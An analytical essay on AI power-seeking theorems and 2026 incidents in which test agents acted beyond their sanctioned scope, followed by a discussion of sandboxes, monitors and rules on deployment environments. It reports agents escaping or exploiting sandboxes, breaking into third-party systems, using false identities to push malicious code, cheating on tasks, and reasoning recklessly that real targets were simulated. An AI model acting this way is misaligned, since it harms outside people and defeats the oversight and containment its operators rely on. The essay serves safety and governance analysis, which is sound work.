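The junction has an advantage over a dead end only if the horizon is longer than one step and the junction leads to more than one destination. As the horizon and the number of destinations increase, the junction becomes the better first step for nearly all goals. Shutdown is an example of a dead end, so a system with a randomly chosen goal and a long horizon would usually do better by avoiding it.

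The theorems don't require values to be drawn in this way. Turner and colleagues take any goal and consider every way of shuffling its values among the places. With three destinations and a very long horizon, the world could end up in four places, including the dead end. If one value is higher than the rest, the dead end receives it in only a quarter of the shuffles. In general, when the long-run outcomes after one step include a copy of those after another, the step with more outcomes is optimal for at least half of the shuffles, provided that the two sets don't overlap. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*. Walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes available, so staying alive is optimal for most goals, even those unrelated to the game's score.

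They define a state's *power* as the reward the system could get from there, averaged over a range of goals and excluding the reward for the present state. Seeking power in this sense isn't always best. In one of their examples, one route leads to three possible outcomes, while another leads more directly to two of those. The first route gives more power, but the second is optimal for two thirds of randomly chosen goals.

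The results assume a finite environment that the system can observe completely, and a system that always chooses the best action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to systems that are close to optimal. Turner and colleagues stress that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligence will seek power. They also discuss a system that can't find some of its options because only two out of an astronomical number of actions lead to them. In practice, such a system may have more power in a place with fewer options that are easier to find, so *n* in the table should count only the destinations that the system knows how to reach. That number depends on the environment but can rise as the system learns.

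### Stopping a system with a long horizon

The example also shows when a time limit offsets a long planning horizon. Suppose that *T* is 100 and there are 99 destinations, but the company always stops the system after its first step. If nothing moves the world on from the junction, the system is choosing between a hundred steps at the junction and a hundred at the dead end. Each is better for half of all goals, just as with a horizon of one step. The system's goal still depends on the distant future, but the system cannot use the junction's extra options.

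If the system can leave behind a program that chooses a destination later, the time limit no longer has this effect, and the junction is again better for about 98.5% of goals. The same would be true if the system could persuade a person to make the choice. A short running time therefore removes the advantage of keeping options open only if the options close when the run ends. The company would have to shut down the computers its group of agents has rented as well as the agents.

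In the reverse case, an agent runs for months but has a horizon of one step. It never has a general reason to prefer the junction, though its many steps still give it many chances to cause an accident.

### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks how far results like these support the fear that a superintelligence would seek power whatever its goals were. He separates two claims that people often conflate: that resources would be useful to a system if it had them, and that it would be rational for the system to pursue them. The second also depends on what the system would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become one, because they don't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad also separates the two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not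 show*.

Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the system doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of its desires. A system that only wants to calculate digits of π might not want to spend even a second on anything else. This is a good answer about downsides of that kind, but part of the reply doesn't depend on the system's desires, because a more capable system would be less likely to fail at acquiring resources whatever it wanted.

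Gallow then supposes that a system's desires are random, and works out which choices they would favour. In a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. With *n* acts, each has at least a 1/2^(*n* − 1) chance of being chosen, provided that the system can care about every difference between their consequences, including how it brought them about. He contrasts this with work, such as that of Turner and colleagues, that describes outcomes more simply. For instance, a goal that concerns only the final state of the world leaves out any dislike of how the system reached it.

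Gallow still finds three biases: a system with random desires is more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. The bias against chance arises because the expected value of an uncertain act averages good and bad outcomes. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. That square root is 1 for an act with a single certain outcome, but only ½ for an act with four equally likely outcomes. The certain act is therefore more often either the best or the worst available. Gallow notes that this bias doesn't straightforwardly favour survival, since keeping a novel and disruptive system running may leave more to chance than ending it.

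The table shows the same bias towards later choices, so Gallow and Turner and colleagues agree more than the objection suggests. Gallow concludes that the biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best, partly because having more choices is not the same as surviving or gaining resources. The table suggests that the bias can still be very strong when one step leaves 99 reachable options and the other leaves none. How much it matters outside such examples depends on whether real decisions have that structure, which the theorems can't establish.

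Later work has mostly raised further doubts about the case for power-seeking. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that a system that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the usual case for dangerous convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support that case. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but gives some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

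Developers also don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to specify good goals, though they may fail to exclude harmful power-seeking. Gallow sets aside the possibility that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as its goal than any alternative. If training reliably gave the coding agent the goal of finishing its assigned work and then stopping, the agent would choose the dead end even if 99% of random goals favoured the junction.

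## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026 several AI developers and a government institute reported that agents had acted on real computers outside their tests. These incidents show what real systems do when there is a way out of their environment, which theorems about random goals can't show. They are a useful check on the two arguments because nobody had staged the opportunities. If access and engineering limit the danger, the agents should have used routes that competent designers could have listed and closed. At least some of the routes should have been ones nobody had listed if capable systems find unexpected ways out.

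### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on the network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do.

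AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions, in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used false identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm.

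People outside the test did much to limit the damage. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences of this kind, at the point where an attack arrives. But AISI had not chosen these defenders and they didn't know about the test, so AISI could not have counted on them when it judged how much harm was possible.

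No agent got out of the sandbox, but none tried to. This is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox was strong, and we can't use it to estimate how often an escape attempt would succeed.

In the table, out-of-scope actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which suggests that the models differed a lot in the same conditions. However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not nine separate decisions. The five other models together had no cases in 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

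AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it had no permitted way to succeed. The prompt doesn't explain every case, since agents also acted out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The worst an agent could do with that access was much the same as before, but the newer models were more likely to do it.

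In October AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. AISI (2026) concludes that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, and that alignment failures also contributed to the incident. AISI no longer provides open internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

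### Internet access left on by mistake

Anthropic had its own incidents, in tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The models were told in their prompts that they were offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had not needed any new or complex vulnerability to do this.

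In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad.

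Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 is about one in twelve. The two totals count different kinds of runs, so these rates don't show that Anthropic's tests were two thousand times safer. Every agent in AISI's test had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted all the runs in which it thought a model could have obtained it. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had an open connection, so nobody can calculate how often a model with an open connection misused it.

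In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after closer study, it judged instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer evidence that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. An unreleased research model had originally stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

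Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An out-of-scope effect requires both a model that attempts it and an environment that allows it, so closing the connection would have prevented the harm without making the models any less willing to cause it. Training can reduce that willingness, apparently quite quickly. In a simulated copy of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate against real targets could be lower.

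### A sandbox that did not hold

Over several weeks in mid-2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate reached the internet and then the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. According to Bouke's summary of the reports, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

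OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws. The company concluded that it needs stronger isolation, with networks arranged so that compromising one component is not enough to reach the internet or other internal systems.

OpenAI also concluded that its internal tests had lacked safeguards that its customers' systems have. The tests did not use the customer setup, which in later experiments could make such break-ins over a hundred times less likely, or an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

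The third conclusion is about monitoring. OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not use them on these tests. It did use them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the investigators had improved their monitoring using what they learned from the incident.

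An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it. One team at OpenAI saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. The staff handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that team's observations meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. Within days the agents got back online by new means. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first warning. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

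Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticised the company for relying on one assessment at the start of the test. He thinks that a long task can create new risks as the system gains abilities, and that each such change calls for a new decision about its tools and whether it should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Monday's list of what the coding agent can reach has the same weakness, because it was out of date by Wednesday.

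Monitors can also fail for the same reason as the model they watch. Anthropic tested several on its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but new ones that check a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's conclusion that its environment was simulated.

There is better evidence for what the agents reached than for why they did it. Wijk and colleagues, the independent investigators, had only six days at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. The investigators don't think it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

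OpenAI's own account partly explains why the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days. Most of them had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating, but many wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had solved the tasks. They therefore continued the attack, which did not improve their scores.

### What 22 incidents have in common

Bouke collected 22 incidents that became public between January 2025 and September 2026, including the ones above. In 20 of them, an agent's action had an effect beyond what its operator had sanctioned. The other two were experiments whose designers had made such effects impossible. Open network egress, a connection the agent could use to send data out, contributed to 19 of the incidents.

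This is weaker support than it seems for the view that the environment decides the outcome, because much of it follows from the definition of an incident. An agent can't break into another company's computers without some connection to them. The category also mixes very different situations. AISI opened the connection deliberately, Anthropic and Irregular left it open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents obtained it through unknown flaws. All three cases are among the 19, so we can't tell from the total whether the designers made a mistake.

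It can't tell us how much an open connection raises the risk either, because nobody knows how common such connections are among agents that caused no incident. All 19 cases with open egress were among the 20 with an out-of-scope effect. If a share *o* of all comparable environments had open egress, an incident was

19 × (1 − *o*) / *o*

times as likely in those environments as in the rest. If *o* is 10%, the factor is 171. If it is 50%, the factor is 19. If it is 95%, the factor is 1 and the connection made no difference.

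Another problem is that blocked attempts rarely become incidents. Suppose that the agents at each of two companies make 100 out-of-scope attempts in total in a year. One company's environment lets 50 through and the other's lets one through. If the companies report every attempt that gets through and nothing else, the public hears of 51 incidents, 50 of them from the weaker environment. It doesn't hear of the 149 blocked attempts. Somebody who reads only the reports will think that environments almost never block an attempt, and will underestimate how often agents try. Bouke concludes that the reports can't be used to estimate either the attempt rate or the boundary yield.

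Organizations seldom publish searches that find nothing, although readers need them to judge how common incidents are. One exception is METR (2026), which reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The public record also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed its own breach, and a company that has never searched could have had incidents without knowing it.

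According to the reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help in 13 of the 22 incidents. For five others, the reports don't cover this. In another test built by Irregular, Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. In six incidents, the agent could not complete its task within its scope, and in nine the reports leave this unclear. Two readers agreed on this question in only 55% of cases, so the count of six is rough.

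### Whether better engineering would have been enough

Some commentators blame the people who built the environments. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, and that the models got out "because someone left the door open". Klonick also quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, ordinary good engineering would have kept the models contained.

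Others think the incidents show that engineering is falling behind. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for whatever holes remain. On this view, the important flaws were ones nobody knew about until the systems found them, as we would expect if the counter-argument is right.

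| Incident | Internet access intended | How the agents got it | Reading that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | None | A mistake left it open | Poor engineering |
| AISI | Open | AISI granted it | Partly each |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | None | Through unknown flaws | Unknown flaws |

Anthropic's incidents closely fit the first reading. Checking the connection before the tests began would have revealed the mistake, without anyone having to predict what a clever model might do.

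AISI had the means to prevent its incident but did not anticipate how an agent would use the internet connection. Any list of the agents' affordances would have included the connection, and AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had thought of the internet as a source of tools, but an agent used it to put pressure on a stranger. Uses of open-ended affordances are usually hard to predict, but AISI could have restricted the connection without predicting this one.

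The OpenAI breach is the best evidence for the second reading. Klonick wrote in July, a month before OpenAI published its technical findings, and an open door is a poor description of a tested sandbox with flaws that nobody knew about. Jake Williams, another specialist whom Klonick quotes, says that anyone who reports that a model escaped the sandbox is also admitting that they built it wrong. In hindsight this is true of every escape, however careful the designers were, so it doesn't favor the first reading. A more useful test is whether OpenAI could have prevented the harm with what it knew beforehand.

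OpenAI could probably have prevented much of this. Engineers can't repair a flaw they don't know about, but they can assume such flaws exist and design the system so that a few of them aren't enough to let an agent out. OpenAI already had monitors and reviewers that it had not switched on for these tests, and it had a warning in May. The unknown flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why they could go on for weeks, during which they reached Hugging Face. Klonick's criticism holds up well on that point.

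The breach therefore counts against the strong claim in the form that matters to a deployer. OpenAI had reason to think that its sandbox limited what the agents could affect, but that limit did not exist. The breach doesn't rule out a real ceiling in a simpler environment, such as the summariser's, because the agents in these incidents ran programs for many hours and most had been told to break into something.

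None of the cases gives the opposing claim much support. In each, a change to the environment that engineers already knew how to make would probably have prevented the harm or cut it short. Cotra's forecast is about later systems and depends on their having the same motivations as these agents. Cotra wants developers and governments to work on removing the motivation to cheat, which would lower the attempt rate. Some of OpenAI's agents already declined to join in when they saw what the others were doing.

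Nearly all this evidence comes from testing and training, where developers often turn safeguards off and ask for attacks. AISI and Anthropic both caution against assuming that agents behave this way in ordinary use. Only one of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit happened in deployment, when an agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025. It is also the only incident in the audit with an out-of-scope effect where the agent did not have open outbound network access. The agent didn't need outbound access because its permissions already covered the live data.

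## Who sets the environment, and whether restrictions last

In most of the incidents of 2026, a barrier was missing or failed. A restriction can also end because somebody decides to lift it, or because the system starts running somewhere it never applied. The argument that access and engineering limit the danger relies on a ceiling on harm, *h*\*(*E*), that is specific to one environment. Suppose people judge the risk in environment *E*₀, and *t* months later the system is in *E*ₜ. The ceiling is now *h*\*(*E*ₜ), which may be much higher even if the model is the same and every restriction in *E*₀ was sound. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the system stays in the environment people assumed when they judged the risk.

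### Pressure to widen access

Most restrictions make an AI somewhat less useful. For example, the company's engineers approve each change the coding agent proposes. If a competitor lets its agent ship changes without approval and delivers new features twice as fast, the company's managers have a reason to drop the approval step, even if they believe it prevents accidents.

Bengio and colleagues write that deployers may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Their examples are limiting an AI's permissions and access, and using AI only in less critical settings. Some of the pressure comes from competition, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as strategically important may face a similar trade-off.

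A company may also drop a restriction because outsiders would bear much of the harm. Suppose that dropping the approval step earns the company $1 million a year but adds a 1% annual chance of an accident that does $500 million of damage, of which the company would pay $50 million. The company gains by dropping the step because its expected cost is only $500,000 a year, even though the total expected damage is $5 million a year. Liability law could correct this by making the company pay for all the damage. But Bengio and colleagues point out that AI harms can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

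This account describes incentives and doesn't measure how often operators give in to them. The share of tools that act, rather than only read or analyse, is growing, as we would expect if operators often give in. But operators can also narrow access. AISI stopped providing open internet access as standard in its cyber tests after a single bad incident.

### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues think that the pressure will eventually win. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, or could get that access by itself. Their argument has roughly these steps:

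1. AI capabilities, including those relevant to loss of control, will keep improving.
2. The gains from using capable systems in critical settings, with wide access, will grow until people no longer want to restrict them or find it too difficult.
3. Society will therefore reach a state of vulnerability. People may bring it about by granting access, or a system may do so by getting round its limits.
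4. In that state, a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control.
5. Nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction while it is in service.
6. Loss of control will therefore probably happen at some point, unless safeguards continually hold it off.

"Loss of control" here includes human extinction and also disasters that people could contain at great cost, so the conclusion is less extreme than it may sound.

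The first step has held up well since Stix and colleagues wrote in November 2025. The second is more doubtful, because some expensive restrictions last. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot instead of two, but large passenger jets still carry two. The rule has lasted partly because regulators impose it on every airline, so no airline loses business to a rival that drops it. Similar rules for AI could weaken the pressure to drop restrictions, but they would have to cover nearly everyone who could create a state of vulnerability, since one careless operator of a critical system might be enough to create one.

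The fourth and fifth steps use "malfunction" in different ways. The fifth step is almost certainly true if the word covers any fault. Stix and colleagues give the example of early GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when a user asked about a certain rare string of letters. But a fault like that would be unlikely to cause loss of control, even in a system with very wide access. If the word covers only faults serious enough to make the fourth step true, the fifth is much less certain. Misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people intended, could be such a fault. Stix and colleagues correctly add that solving alignment would still leave other kinds of malfunction, but they don't show that those would be serious enough.

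They also argue that the danger recurs, because any change in a system's capabilities, access or setting changes its risk, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". But repeated deployments, like the repeated steps of a system's long run, make disaster nearly certain only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds about 2%.

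Stix and colleagues don't estimate any of these probabilities and say the outcome is not settled. They recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability if possible, and rejecting a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. If society reaches that state anyway, they recommend several layers of defence, including threat modelling, testing, monitoring and emergency plans. Their argument makes it plausible that restrictions will loosen in some critical settings, but it does not show that loss of control is close to inevitable once they do.

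### Use inside the developer's organisation

A new model usually runs first inside the organisation that built it. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the most capable systems are probably running where outsiders can't inspect them.

An AI developer's internal environment can be quite different from a customer's. The customer's coding agent can change one software project, while the developer's own agent might change the code that trains the next model or work on the computers that hold the current model's parameters. If it made a harmful change to the training code, later models could carry the effects to every customer. The developer's agent may also run without the filters that protect the public product from misuse by strangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests that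 lacked several of the safeguards applied to its customers' use.

In other respects, a developer's internal use of a model may be safer than public use. The developer knows the model best, has far fewer users to watch, and can stop every copy at once. So it is hard to say in general which is more dangerous. But a finding that the public product is safe with its filters and standing instructions is weak evidence that internal use is safe without them.

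The timing of the risk assessment also matters. If a developer uses a model internally for thirteen weeks before release and carries out its main risk assessment in the last two, the model will already have spent eleven weeks in what may be its most critical environment.

### When anyone can download the model

If a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it and decide what it connects to. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently gives up controls such as monitoring use, banning users, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

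Safety cases that rely on restrictions typically assume that nobody will modify the model or steal its weights. These assumptions fail once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and modify the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can still rely on these assumptions for its own model, but an open model with the same capabilities may soon be available without the restrictions. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up.

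| Estimate | Date | Compared on | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The first two figures are averages from *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI collects its studies of the subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with earlier closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) started from the score of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before 3 December.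 The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These estimates use different tests, so the rows don't form a trend. They also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure rose to 93 only because another 29 days had passed. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the time between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its open release is longer than the table shows.

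In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to a limited group that included trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3, an open model with similar strengths, came out in August. In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, and are defending their own company's release policy, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber tasks. Anthropic's restriction therefore worked, but only until a similar open model was released.

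Developers also can't limit how long people run an open model. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about seventy times for the price of one Opus run, though it didn't get as far per run, so the extra attempts might not make up the difference.

These users can now run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of the out-of-scope actions in AISI's own tests in July. The comparison covers only capability, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may be more or less likely than Mythos 5 to act out of scope. But no single organisation can now ensure that everyone who runs a model this capable keeps it in a sandbox.

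Publishing a model's weights can also make a stricter environment possible. A closed model normally runs on computers operated by its developer or a cloud provider, so its users have to be online. The company's summariser, the best example of a low ceiling on harm, runs on a computer with no network connection, so it almost certainly needs an open model. But publishing the weights lets other people remove every restriction.

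### Changes in the surrounding world

An AI's environment can change even if the operator keeps every permission the same, partly because other people repair their software. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before similar open models arrive. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining weaknesses every two months. If open models trail by three months, 35% of the weaknesses are left when they come out, and if they trail by seven months, 9% are left.

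Publishing a security fix can briefly create a new danger, because attackers can use the fix to find the weakness. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when a web browser fix is published and when it reaches users, for about $1,000. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes quickly.

People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different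 defenders. Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who could use the model during an attack, and most hospitals have nobody who could.

Other organisations' AI systems are also part of the environment. The number of possible links between agents grows faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred. If the company's suppliers start using agents to read its messages and place orders, its own agents can reach further without anyone at the company giving them more access. Many of those agents may also run on the same few models. Bengio and colleagues warn that one fault can then spread across several sectors at once, and that repairing a model after deployment disrupts the services that depend on it.

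The system may change too. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning signs of loss of control, including gradual drift in a model's behaviour over successive deployments. It proposes a scale from 0, for no warning signs anywhere, to 5, for large-scale harm after corrective measures have failed. The levels in between rise from signs seen only in research, to isolated incidents in real use, to consistent patterns across different deployments. An operator could use a scale like this to decide when a risk assessment is out of date, though by level 3 several incidents have already occurred.

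### What the rules assume about where a model runs

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its voluntary code of practice, applies to providers of the most advanced models and not to AI systems. Providers who sign it still agree that their risk assessments should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the architecture of the surrounding system, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

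The chapter addresses change through continuous assessment. Providers run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as a change in affordances, user access or computing power. For example, a provider could decide to test a model again before first giving it internet access. Providers also monitor the model after its release and take account of serious incidents. Their safety frameworks must cover models they develop or use as well as those they sell, so internal use is within scope. However, the chapter requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and in certain later circumstances, so a model used internally before its release may get only the lighter evaluations.

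The words "reasonably foreseeable" set another limit. A provider can foresee that customers will connect its model to a web browser, but not that an engineer at one customer will lend an agent a password. The provider would have to learn about such things from its customers, and the chapter encourages this kind of cooperation.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that release and distribution strategies and the potential to remove guardrails influence systemic risk. In the United States, by contrast, a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

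Developers' own safety frameworks mostly start from the model rather than its environment. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. That year, Stix and colleagues compared two thresholds for automating AI research that treated the environment differently. Anthropic's depended on ability, so a model that met it would meet it wherever it ran. An unchanged model could cross Google DeepMind's threshold, which depended on use, because its developer gave it more work. The disadvantage of a threshold based on use is that nobody can observe a model crossing it until after that use has happened.

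A threshold also has to lead to some precaution, and many precautions depend on where the model runs. If a developer's risk report relies on monitoring, its conclusion applies only where someone is monitoring the model. The report may be right about the public product but not apply to an internal test or a copy on someone else's machine.

### Judging the model or judging the deployment

Regulators and developers can judge risk once for each model or separately for each deployment. Judging the model is far more manageable. The experts who led drafting of the Commission's chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, whereas a single popular model may have many thousands of deployments. Developers also know things that deployers don't, such as what data they trained the model on and what went wrong during development. And a finding that a model can't do something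 even under favourable conditions remains valid when the deployment environment changes, provided nobody improves the model.

Someone also has to look at all the deployments together to notice the total risk. If a thousand deployments each have an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, every deployer might reasonably regard its own risk as negligible, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%.

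The case for judging each deployment is that the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. A rule based only on the model would treat the company's summariser and its group of agents alike, so it would be too strict for the summariser or too lax for the agents. Tests also miss problems that appear in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real conversations. In another study, retraining language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their scores on standard tests. A deployer who retrains a model in this way is running a somewhat different model from the one its developer assessed.

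Which approach is better depends largely on who can still change the environment. For a closed model, the developer can assess the model's capabilities, and each deployer can assess the access it needs and reassess whenever that access grows. A company should reassess a model before giving its agents cloud credentials, even if it assessed the same model as a summariser a month earlier. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to judge the model for the most dangerous environment in which someone is likely to run it, including environments that will exist only after more agents and tools are in use.
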